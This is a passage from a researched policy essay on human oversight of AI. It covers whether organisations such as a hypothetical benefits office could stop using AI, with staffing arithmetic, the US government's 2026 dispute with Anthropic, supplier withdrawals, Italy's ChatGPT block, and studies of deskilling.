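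Both methods assume that people agree on what counts as an error. In a pilot study for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians rated the same 50 decisions, each of which the researchers had identified as a clinical AI system's first error. The clinicians' agreement on whether a decision contained an error was 0.28 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on whether it was unacceptable was 0.04. Benefit rules are probably more definite than clinical judgments, but two caseworkers can still disagree about whether a couple live together, so the office would need to have at least two people independently decide some of the 30 claims.

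A high override rate is also hard to interpret. Gaudeul and colleagues report that participants followed the advice in only 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased, so their frequent overrides did not filter out the biased advice. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends looking at individual cases, the reasons for rejections and the time spent on reviews, as well as the correction rate.

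Recorded reasons are useful because a bias in overrides may not show in any single case. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, discusses a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges departed from identical risk scores in racially patterned ways. The judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and researchers found the pattern only later, by analysing many cases together. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which discusses AI in public services, also notes that an override rate covers only the outputs that reviewers see. If the benefits office sent only refusals for review, reviewers would not see the claims that the system had wrongly granted.

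### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green (2021, revised 2022) made the best-known argument that human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people are unable to perform the oversight these policies expect. In his view, the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms by offering reassurance without fixing the flaws, and they help agencies and vendors avoid accountability. For example, a ministry that wouldn't let a faulty program refuse benefits on its own might deploy it with a reviewer who signs each refusal, and then blame the reviewer for the program's mistakes.

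Green proposed institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

Walter (2023), in a policy brief that draws on Green, concluded more narrowly that regulators should rely on human monitors only where someone has proven that they prevent harm in the case at hand. He also complained that the AI Act didn't consider human error in supervision. That is too strong for the adopted text, because Article 14 names automation bias. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* acknowledges the criticism but also discusses positive effects, and responds by setting out what effective oversight would require.

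The later experiments support part of Green's case. Gaudeul and colleagues found that professionals in two of the fields the AI Act treats as high-risk didn't prevent discrimination by a biased system. The study of default judgments shows that people and AI can do better together, but there the AI helped people with their own review, rather than people supervising an AI's decisions. That study also fits Green's proposal well, because the researchers measured the benefit instead of assuming it.

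There is little evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most of the literature is conceptual or based on controlled studies of artificial tasks, so we don't know much about how reviewers behave after two years of checking 75 claims a day. But Green's argument about legitimacy applies whenever a policy accepts reviewers' presence as a safeguard without asking for evidence that they catch errors, even if they sometimes do.

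### Reversing a decision and undoing its effects

Overriding a decision after it has taken effect can correct the record without repairing the damage. HMRC's use of travel data led to 23,794 enquiries in its first rollout, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that HMRC had wrongly suspended payments to about 13,700 families. About 9,600 others were ineligible, and 500 cases remained unresolved. Eve Craven, whom the BBC interviewed, lost her payments after a five-day trip to New York with her son.

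HMRC can restore a payment and pay the arrears, but a critic quoted in The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* said that even a short suspension can leave a low-income family with missed rent, in debt or reliant on food banks. Arrears don't cancel a late fee or remove a missed payment from a credit record. Correcting the decisions also took work from both claimants and HMRC, which handled more than 22,500 calls from claimants between August 2025 and February 2026.

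Compensation can cover some of what arrears leave out, but it tends to come late. Robodebt's victims received about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026, nearly seven years after the scheme ended, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some losses, such as a college course that a claimant gave up because her payments stopped, have no obvious price. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* for "counterfactual reparation", in which institutions acknowledge and repair the alternatives that a failed AI-mediated decision closed off.

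Delaying the effect is usually easier than undoing it. Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed 'cavalier' over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* describes HMRC's revised process, which gives claimants at least a month to show that they are entitled to the benefit and another month to respond before HMRC considers ending payments. An officer who learns in the third week that a family never boarded the flight can close the case before the family loses any money.

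## What an organisation needs in order to stop using AI

To stop using its AI system, the benefits office needs a fallback that can decide every claim. It can check each part of that fallback while the AI system is still running.

### The parts of a fallback

The office needs enough people to decide each day's claims without AI. A manager can work out how many by dividing the day's claims by the number one person decides in a day, then allowing for absence. If each person decides eight claims a day, 3,000 claims take 375 people at work, or 429 on the payroll if one in eight is on leave or sick. The manager has to leave out vacant posts and anyone whom another department's emergency plan also relies on.

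Reviewers also need the skill to decide a claim from the beginning, which may fade when a machine takes over the work. To check, a supervisor can give each reviewer ten closed claims with the system's output removed, time the work, and calculate an error rate by comparing the answers with decisions upheld on appeal.

Even skilled caseworkers need complete files and an up-to-date manual to decide claims without the system. If the system reads each payslip as it arrives and keeps only a monthly total, a caseworker has nothing to check the total against. If the ministry changed the treatment of rent last year, and the engineers updated the software but nobody updated the manual, caseworkers would apply the old rule to every claim. The office can look for both problems by giving the manual and 50 randomly chosen files to a caseworker from another office who has never used the system, and recording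 everything that person has to ask for.

The office also needs a list of every place it uses AI, including inside products it bought for other reasons. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* shows how incomplete such lists can be. When US agencies had to remove Anthropic's models in 2026, FedScoop searched 20 agencies' public inventories of their AI uses. About half mentioned Anthropic or its model Claude, which FedScoop thought was almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's inventory didn't mention Claude, although about 100 of its engineers had been using Anthropic's products to write code. The Department of Veterans Affairs had a security product from another firm that used Claude through Amazon's cloud service.

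Caseworkers also need software that can open a claim, calculate an award and send a payment with the AI turned off. An engineer can test this by disconnecting the model in a spare copy of the office's software and trying to take one claim from application to payment. The test may reveal failures in unexpected places, such as a payment program that accepts only claims with a risk score, or a search box for old files that runs on the same model.

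The office's contracts must allow it to leave its AI supplier. A lawyer can check this by drafting the termination letter and listing what the office would still owe, how much notice it must give, and in what form the supplier would return the office's data. The lawyer should also check how much warning the office would get if the supplier ended the contract.

Finally, the fallback has to handle the whole workload. The office could start with a small trial, with 13 of its 40 reviewers deciding 104 claims a day by hand for a fortnight. The other 27 would have to check about 2,900 outputs a day, in four and a half minutes each, so even a small trial would probably need borrowed staff. The trial also wouldn't reveal problems that appear only at full volume. If each claim takes one ten-minute phone call, 13 caseworkers need three phone lines, but 375 need at least 63.

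### The benefits office's exit

Suppose the office finds from these checks that each reviewer now decides 8 claims a day instead of 10, then loses the AI system overnight. Its 40 reviewers can decide 320 claims a day, so 2,680 of the 3,000 daily claims join the queue. Ignoring absence, the office needs 375 reviewers to keep up, 335 more than it has.

The office can hire 25 people a month and takes three months to train them. It needs 14 monthly intakes, the last with 10 people. The last group joins at the end of month 14 and finishes training at the end of month 17.

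The queue grows fastest at the start, because nobody new can decide a claim until month 5. With 20 working days in a month, it gains 53,600 claims in each of the first four months. After that, each new group decides another 200 claims a day, so the daily shortfall drops to 2,480, then 2,280, and so on until it reaches zero in month 18. By then 547,200 claims are waiting. If claims are decided in order, someone who applies that month will wait about nine months for a decision.

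With 375 caseworkers, the office could keep up with new claims but not clear the queue, so its exit from AI would still be incomplete. To clear the queue within a year, it would have to decide 2,280 more claims a day, which would take another 285 caseworkers. It would need 660 caseworkers for that year and 375 afterwards.

The table changes one assumption at a time. The figures for hiring, pace and volume each improve by about a quarter, and training is a third shorter.

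| Change to the plan | Months until the queue stops growing | Claims waiting by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17 | 547,200 |
| Training takes two months, not three | 16 | 493,600 |
| The office hires 31 people a month, not 25 | 14 | 477,600 |
| Each person decides 10 claims a day, not 8 | 14 | 453,000 |
| 2,250 claims arrive each day, not 3,000 | 13 | 321,800 |
| The AI system runs for the first six months | 17 | 237,600 |
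| The AI system runs for all 17 months | 17 | 0 |

The most important assumption is when the system stops. With the same 40 people and the same hiring rate, an office can manage a planned exit but fail completely in a sudden one. An office that chooses to leave and keeps the system running until its new staff are ready still needs 17 months, but builds up no queue. Six months' notice removes more than half of the queue if the office starts hiring the day it gets the notice.

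Among the other assumptions, claim volume has the largest effect because fewer claims reduce both the daily shortfall and the number of people to hire. Restoring the old pace of 10 claims a day helps less because it speeds up only 40 people during the first four months.

All of these figures are optimistic because they assume that nobody resigns and that reviewers keep deciding claims while somebody else trains the recruits. If 2% of staff leave each month, an office of 300 loses six people, and about a quarter of that month's intake only replaces them. If ten reviewers trained recruits instead of deciding claims, the queue would grow by a further 1,600 claims a month.

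### Doing less of the work

The ministry might reduce the number of claims that need a decision. Suppose 1,200 of the 3,000 daily claims are annual renewals. If the ministry renewed awards every two years instead, renewals would eventually fall to 600 a day and total claims to 2,400. Suppose it also dropped a complicated rule about savings, so that each caseworker could again decide 10 claims a day. The office would then need 240 people instead of 375. It could have them in 11 months, with 300,000 claims waiting.

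Each of these changes costs someone money. Under two-year renewals, some claimants keep receiving money for up to a year after their entitlement ends, and others wait longer for an increase they are owed. The ministry can estimate both effects from old records by counting how many renewals changed the award. Dropping the savings rule gives money to people the legislature meant to exclude, so the office can't make that change alone.

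An office that decides fewer claims without AI can still count as having ended its reliance on it if the ministry openly states and accepts the lower volume. If the office keeps promising to decide every claim but leaves people waiting, it has only halted the AI system.

The office could also temporarily reduce its workload. Its 40 reviewers, who can decide 320 claims a day, could start with claims where rent is overdue, while the office pays everyone else a flat provisional amount. This would protect more people than working through the queue in order, but the office would later have to recover money from people who turned out not to qualify. Recovering money this way can go very badly, as it did in Robodebt.

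### The order against Anthropic

Governments and companies rarely publish this sort of arithmetic when they announce that they are dropping an AI system. Often they are changing supplier.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump told all US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it. The Pentagon had wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic had insisted on contract terms against mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work.

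Some agencies replaced Claude with another model. The State Department moved StateChat, its internal chatbot, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026), the new version's data ended in May 2024, while the Claude version had data from June 2025, so staff lost about a year of information. Treasury engineers who had coded with Anthropic's tools moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and began testing xAI's Grok. A spokesman told FedScoop that the move had "proceeded easily".

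The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's human resources, stopped using Claude for summaries, drafting and decision support shortly after the announcement. A spokeswoman said this should not affect its functions because the tool was still in its first stages. Its staff had not yet come to rely on Claude. The International Trade Administration, part of the Commerce Department, also told FedScoop that it no longer used Claude, and named no replacement. Other agencies were less prepared. NASA had one Claude chatbot on trial and another planned, and it wasn't clear that either had a replacement ready. The Department of Health and Human Services disabled Claude before telling its divisions to find out which of their systems depended on it.

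The Pentagon took longest. Its research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other models. He said this included all the work on the Maven Smart System, the platform on which the Pentagon organises its intelligence, which had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

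MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* gives a different account. On 5 October an official told the BBC that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. But several people familiar with the matter said that it had still been using Claude the week before, for intelligence and in operations against Iran, and that Claude was part of Maven. Michael and the official had reason to describe the move as fast and complete, while the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous and included contractors who may have had their own interests. By both accounts, the Pentagon missed its August deadline.

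The Pentagon took a little over seven months to switch AI suppliers, even though several other companies were ready to sell it a replacement. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that such systems "are not just plug and play". If the Pentagon had wanted people to do the work instead, it would also have needed more analysts to go through the satellite images and drone footage that officers feed into these models.

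The Pentagon never tried to reduce its reliance on AI. Michael said relying on one model had been a mistake, and his remedy was to use several. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that at the end of August the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to its staff AI portal, which already offered Gemini. One official told Vincent that their team has a new rule against bringing in any work it hasn't run through AI at least once. After a few years of following this rule, a team will find it harder to work without a model, though it will be able to change models more easily.

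Court rulings meanwhile changed which agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, paused the president's directive. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, then offered Anthropic's products again, and GSA (2026) described this as a return to the position before 27 February. On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic. According to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), she found that the government had punished the company for its criticism, denied it notice and a hearing, and exceeded its powers under procurement law.

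Lin's ruling didn't oblige anyone to use Claude. The Business Times' *Anthropic wins court challenge to US supply chain risk label* quotes her as saying the Pentagon remained free to move to other suppliers, and the Pentagon had kept winding down its use of Claude while her earlier order was in force. On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a separate designation under a different law by two votes to one. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform some national security tasks.

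The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling against the wider ban stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

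Both courts were deciding whether the government had lawfully excluded one supplier. An agency that followed the dispute would have learned whose models it could buy, but not whether its staff could work without AI.

### When the supplier withdraws

The federal agencies had six months, but an order that took effect at once led Anthropic to disable its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer in the world on 12 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the US government had ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, including its own non-citizen staff. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) reports that the company cut off everybody because it had no reliable way of checking its users' nationality.

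The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that the suspension lasted 19 days and that the models came back with new safeguards and changed access terms, so a business might have had to adapt its work a second time.

The order named two models, so a customer could move its work to another model from Anthropic or a rival and still rely on AI. If a customer had no substitute ready, the work stopped. The only customers that ended their reliance on AI were those whose own staff took over the work and kept up with it, and they did so for less than three weeks.

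A 19-day suspension contains about 13 working days. If the benefits office's system had run only on one of those models, 34,840 claims would have joined the queue. The system could probably have decided them all soon after it returned, but at five minutes a claim, the 40 reviewers would have needed nine full days of doing nothing else to check the results. They would have been strongly tempted to approve the results without checking them properly.

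Suppliers also withdraw for commercial reasons. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor, an AI coding assistant, after Elon Musk's SpaceXAI bought Cursor. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident the new owner would respect its terms of service. According to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026), OpenAI set the end date at 12 November, the latest it thought the contract allowed. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models served 5% of the tool's customers, and Anthropic promised more computing capacity for the Claude models in Cursor. Programmers who lost OpenAI's models would still use AI to write code.

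The arrangement protected Cursor because it already had other suppliers connected. It would also protect the benefits office if the office lost one vendor, but not if a regulator suspended AI decisions on benefits altogether or if every available model made the same mistake about the rent rules.

### Companies that put people back

Some companies that handed work to AI have since hired people to do it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting human agents again because it had focused too much on cost, and quality had suffered. He wanted customers to always be able to reach a person.

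Klarna kept the assistant, which still answered most enquiries. The new human agents let customers bypass the AI, so the change resembles an override more than an exit. To stop using the assistant, Klarna would also have needed people for the two-thirds of chats it handled. By Klarna's own estimate, that means about 700 agents, and probably more if new staff work more slowly than those who left.

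The Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its decision sooner. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot to answer calls. The Finance Sector Union objected, saying that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phone. In August the bank admitted that it had misjudged whether it needed the roles, apologised, and let the staff keep their jobs. It could do this within weeks because it could still ask the 45 trained staff to stay. A year later it would have had to recruit and train replacements, as the benefits office does. The bank didn't announce an end to its use of AI.

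### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT

Italy is a rare case of a whole country losing an AI tool at once. At the end of March 2023 the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The company restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks later.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used the block as a natural experiment in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They followed more than 8,000 people in Italy and other European countries who were professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in the Italians' output after the block with the change in the other countries over the same hours, so that anything affecting programmers everywhere, such as a holiday, would cancel out. The Italians' output fell by about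 50% over the first two business days and then recovered.

The recovery could mean that Italian programmers quickly got used to working without ChatGPT. But the paper also found that Italians increasingly searched for and used tools to get round internet blocks, including Tor, which hides a user's location. Some of the recovery may therefore come from people who were using ChatGPT again, which would mean the halt had failed. The output figures don't distinguish them from those who had gone back to writing code unaided.

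In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 GitHub users and found a more mixed result. Less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code after the block, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The fall of one half is therefore a weak basis for predicting what other groups would lose.

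Code on GitHub is also an imperfect measure of work, since a programmer may spend a day reading documentation and post no code. The block covered ChatGPT but not other coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot, so some programmers may have switched to those. The study also followed individuals, who don't need a budget or a contract to change how they work.

The main limit of the Italian evidence is that the ban came so early. Italy banned ChatGPT four months after its release, when almost every programmer there had learned to code without it. They still had their skills, manuals and old tools. If the benefits office had been banned from using its AI system in the first week, 200 caseworkers would still have been working there.

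## How the ability to work without AI is lost

An organisation that has used AI for years is less prepared to work without it than Italy's programmers were in 2023, even if its power to override the AI hasn't changed. At the benefits office, the button that reverses a refusal works the same in the tenth year as in the first, but over that time the reviewers stop practising, the office trains no new caseworkers, managers cut posts, engineers rewrite the procedures around the system, and the number of claims grows beyond what people could handle.

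This loss is hard to see from inside an organisation. Jacob Sherson, who directs the Center for Hybrid Intelligence at Aarhus University, predicts in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that deskilling "will be visible only in hindsight". The psychologist James Reason called weaknesses "latent" when they go unnoticed in an organisation until another failure exposes them, and losing the ability to work without AI is a latent risk in that sense. The office's monthly report might show more claims decided and fewer complaints in the same year that the last person who can assess a self-employed claimant's income retires.

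### Skills that nobody practises

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why the person an organisation keeps for emergencies is often badly prepared for them. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, where designers automated the routine work and left an operator to monitor the machine and take over when it failed. Skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who was once experienced may be effectively inexperienced after years of monitoring. Taking over also requires more skill than routine operation, because something has already gone wrong.

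Bainbridge noted that the operators of her time still had skills from their years of manual work, and that later generations would not. She also argued that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

It is easy to mismeasure this loss. A reviewer who checks 75 claims a day with the system and decides 8 without it has mostly lost a tool, and the difference says little about her skill. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* offers a way to separate a missing tool from a changed person. It uses the term "residual human state" for what someone carries forward after working with AI, including competence, judgment, motivation and bias. It defines the effect of AI use as

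ΔX = Φ(X₀, Γ) − Φ(X₀, Γᶜ)

where X₀ is the person's state at the start, Γ is their history of working with AI, Γᶜ is a comparison history, and Φ gives the state that each history leads to.

Suppose the reviewer decided 10 claims a day before the AI system arrived and, three years later, decides 8 a day without it. A before-and-after comparison gives a loss of 2. But if she would have reached 11 by continuing to decide claims by hand, using AI has reduced her unaided output by 3. If the rules have become so complicated that she would now manage only 7 even if she had never used AI, using it has not reduced her unaided output at all. Researchers can't observe how she would have done without AI, so they have to compare groups of people or periods of time, and their results depend on how well these match.

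The best-known study of professionals, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. At the end of 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and it ran on some days but not others. The study compared 795 colonoscopies the doctors performed in the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 they performed without it in the three months afterwards.

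The share of these colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one fell by an estimated 31% (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%). The doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they had already learned how to look for adenomas.

Critics doubt that lost skill explains the whole fall. In *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. The number rose mainly because Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres with room for other patients. The study has no record of how long the doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which might have shown whether they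 were hurrying. Osmani also asked whether someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, or whether they had only changed their habits.

The study's other results give some support to the critics. With the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, which was also below the 28.4% they found before the AI was introduced. If the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, the AI should have made up for it. This difference could be due to chance, and over-reliance might have lowered the aided rate too, but a change in workload or patients would also explain why both the aided and unaided rates were low. The centres with the highest rates beforehand had the largest falls, which can happen when rates return to normal after an unusually good period.

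In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two colleagues called their work "hypothesis-generating". *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Budzyń study.

A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial's measure was how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

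| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after it stopped using AI differed significantly from its results before it started. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that deskilling may be temporary and end once doctors stop using AI. If so, experienced staff would regain their skills simply by working without it.

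The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a modest loss, however. For the experienced doctors, its estimate of the change in odds ranges from a 24% fall to a 12% rise, which overlaps with the Polish estimate. The AI hadn't improved these doctors' results, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the inexperienced doctors performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase. The experienced doctors' colonoscopies before and after AI were less than ten months apart on average, so the trial doesn't show what happens after ten years of using AI.

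People can also repeat an AI's mistakes after they stop using it. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* discusses an experiment by Vicente and colleagues in which 86 medical students practised diagnosis with or without a simulated AI that was usually right but consistently wrong about one type of case. The students who had used the AI repeated its mistake when they later worked without it, although they did slightly better on some other cases. The paper uses the result only as an illustration because the original analysis treated each student's answers as independent.

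An office that stops using an AI system because the system is biased may still have biased reviewers. If they have spent five years watching the system refuse claimants with foreign income, they may go on refusing such claimants by hand. The office would need to retrain them even though they could decide claims quickly.

### Juniors who never learn the work

Experienced reviewers may recover a skill through practice, but their replacements may never have learned it. Suppose a tenth of the benefits office's 40 reviewers leave each year, and the office replaces them with people who have only ever checked the system's decisions. After six years, 21 of the 40 would have any experience deciding claims by hand, and after ten years, only 14 would.

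The office would then have trouble training anyone else. Its 17-month exit plan would have up to 75 people in training at a time. If an experienced caseworker can train five people at once, the office needs 15 trainers. After ten years it would have only 14 experienced caseworkers, too few even if they did nothing but teach.

Evidence from programming suggests that beginners learn less when AI does the work for them. In their study for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them. A random half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz taken without AI immediately afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to oversee AI that writes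 code.

The engineers with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, which could be due to chance. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas tended to do well on the quiz, while those who had it write the code did badly on it. The engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. The sample was small, and the engineers took the quiz the same day, so it didn't measure what they would have known a year later.

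Results from schools are less clear than people often suggest. Bastani and colleagues gave secondary school students a GPT-4 chatbot while they practised mathematics. In their published analysis, these students did better during practice but scored about 5 percentage points lower than other students in a later exam without the chatbot. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* reanalysed the data and found that the difference in exam scores was no longer statistically reliable after allowing for the small number of classrooms (44).

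A second version of the chatbot, which worked as a tutor, raised practice scores by 36 points, but the reanalysis found no detectable difference in exam scores. Teachers who looked only at the practice scores would have thought the students had learned a lot. The exam took place minutes after the practice, so neither result is strong evidence about long-term learning.

AI can also help people learn. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* cites a study by Lira and colleagues in which people wrote better without AI after practising with it. It also reanalyses a study by Cabitza and Vicente of 289 medical students. Some of the students were told after each case whether they and the AI had been right. They were later 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate without AI than students who had received only its advice. But the correct answer to every case in the later test was "positive", so they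 may just have become more inclined to give that answer.

How a junior uses AI therefore seems to matter more than whether they use it, and an employer can't tell from the finished work how they used it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) makes this point about competitive programming. The study followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete without supervision, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to the entry lists of two international contests that ban AI and supervise competitors in person. The results fit the explanation that the contests' qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI alongside practice and excluded people who used it instead of practice. However, these are unusually keen programmers, and the study didn't assign anyone to use AI in either way.

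The data that AI companies collect don't fill this gap. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a "stock–formation gap": records of AI use show much more about how people apply skills they already have than about whether the next generation is acquiring them. Its main example is the Anthropic Economic Index, which draws on more than four million conversations with Claude and shows AI use concentrated among skilled professionals. The paper argues that these records would be a poor way to detect whether AI is eroding learning at scale, but it doesn't claim that this is happening.

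Junior workers also learn from working beside experts. Matt Beane of the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that AI helps senior engineers work faster but can harm younger workers who benefit from collaborating with them. A senior caseworker who used to give simple claims to a trainee might now give them to the system. This is quicker for her, but the trainee loses the practice.

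### Posts, procedures and volume

The benefits office could lose its ability to work without AI even if everyone kept their skills, because replacing the caseworkers it has let go would take over a year. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, by contrast, could reverse its job cuts within weeks because the staff hadn't left.

Procedures change more gradually. At first the office has a manual that a caseworker can follow, and the software applies the same rules. Then the ministry adopts rules that would be too laborious for people to apply, such as recalculating every award each week from tax records. Nobody writes a manual for this because nobody does it by hand. To stop using the software, the office would need a new manual and a simpler rule. Staff could probably write the manual in a few months if the people who understood the old process were still around, but changing the rule might need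 new legislation.

The number of claims grows for a similar reason. Reviewing an award takes very little staff time while the system does it, so the ministry might replace annual renewals with quarterly ones. If 1,200 of the 3,000 daily claims are renewals, the change would raise renewals to 4,800 a day and total claims to 6,600. Deciding them all by hand would take 825 caseworkers, each handling eight a day. The 40 reviewers could still override the system's decisions, but they would have less than three minutes to check each one.

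Even without quarterly renewals, the office would need 375 caseworkers to stop relying on AI, compared with the 200 it once had. Growth in claims accounts for 100 of the extra 175, more than the 75 needed because people out of practice work more slowly.

Researchers have studied lost skills much more than the other changes, so most of the times in this table are estimates for an office like this one.

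| What has changed | What would reverse it | How quickly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experienced staff are out of practice | Doing the work again | Possibly within months after a short period of AI use; unknown after many years |
| Juniors never learned the work | Training a new cohort, with experienced people to teach it | Years, if the work takes years to master |
| The office has cut posts | A budget, recruitment and training | Weeks if the staff haven't left; otherwise a year or more |
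| Procedures assume the system | A usable manual, complete files and rules that people can apply | Months, or longer if the law has to change |
| Volume has grown | Fewer reviews, or many more staff | Quickly if the ministry created the extra work; slowly if the public has come to expect it |

### People who can work without AI but won't

Some people can still work without AI but don't want to. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, came across this while testing how much AI speeds up software developers. Developers submitted tasks from their own work, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of the developers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, even when paid $50 an hour. Other developers declined to take part at all.

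The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI would have helped most, so METR considered its measurements of speed unreliable. The finding rests on what developers told METR, and these developers may not be typical. It also doesn't show that they had lost any skill. Someone who can write a test program in three hours may reasonably refuse to when an AI can write it in ten minutes.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a set of randomised trials with 1,222 participants in total. These trials came closer to separating lost ability from unwillingness. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, with or without an assistant that ran on GPT-5 and already had the answers. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone solved the same three problems alone. People who had used it solved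 57% of the problems, compared with 74% in the other group. They also skipped 20%, compared with 11%, although there was no penalty for a wrong answer.

A flaw in how this trial excluded people probably left the group without AI stronger. The researchers removed anyone who had solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people with the assistant could pass that test without understanding fractions. They dropped 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, either for low scores or for failing an attention check.

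In the second trial, everyone took a test of easy problems beforehand, and the gap shrank. The group that had used AI solved 71% of the final problems and the other group 77%. Their skipping rates were 10% and 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the third trial, on reading comprehension, performance was also worse once the AI was gone.

Giving up doesn't explain the whole difference, because people who had used AI also got fewer of the problems they attempted right. In the first trial they got about 71% right, compared with about 83% for those who hadn't used AI. In the second trial the figures were about 79% and 83%. People in the second trial who said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers did worst, solving 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints solved 76%. These two groups had scored similarly on the earlier test, but they chose their own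 way of using the assistant, so something else about them could explain the gap.

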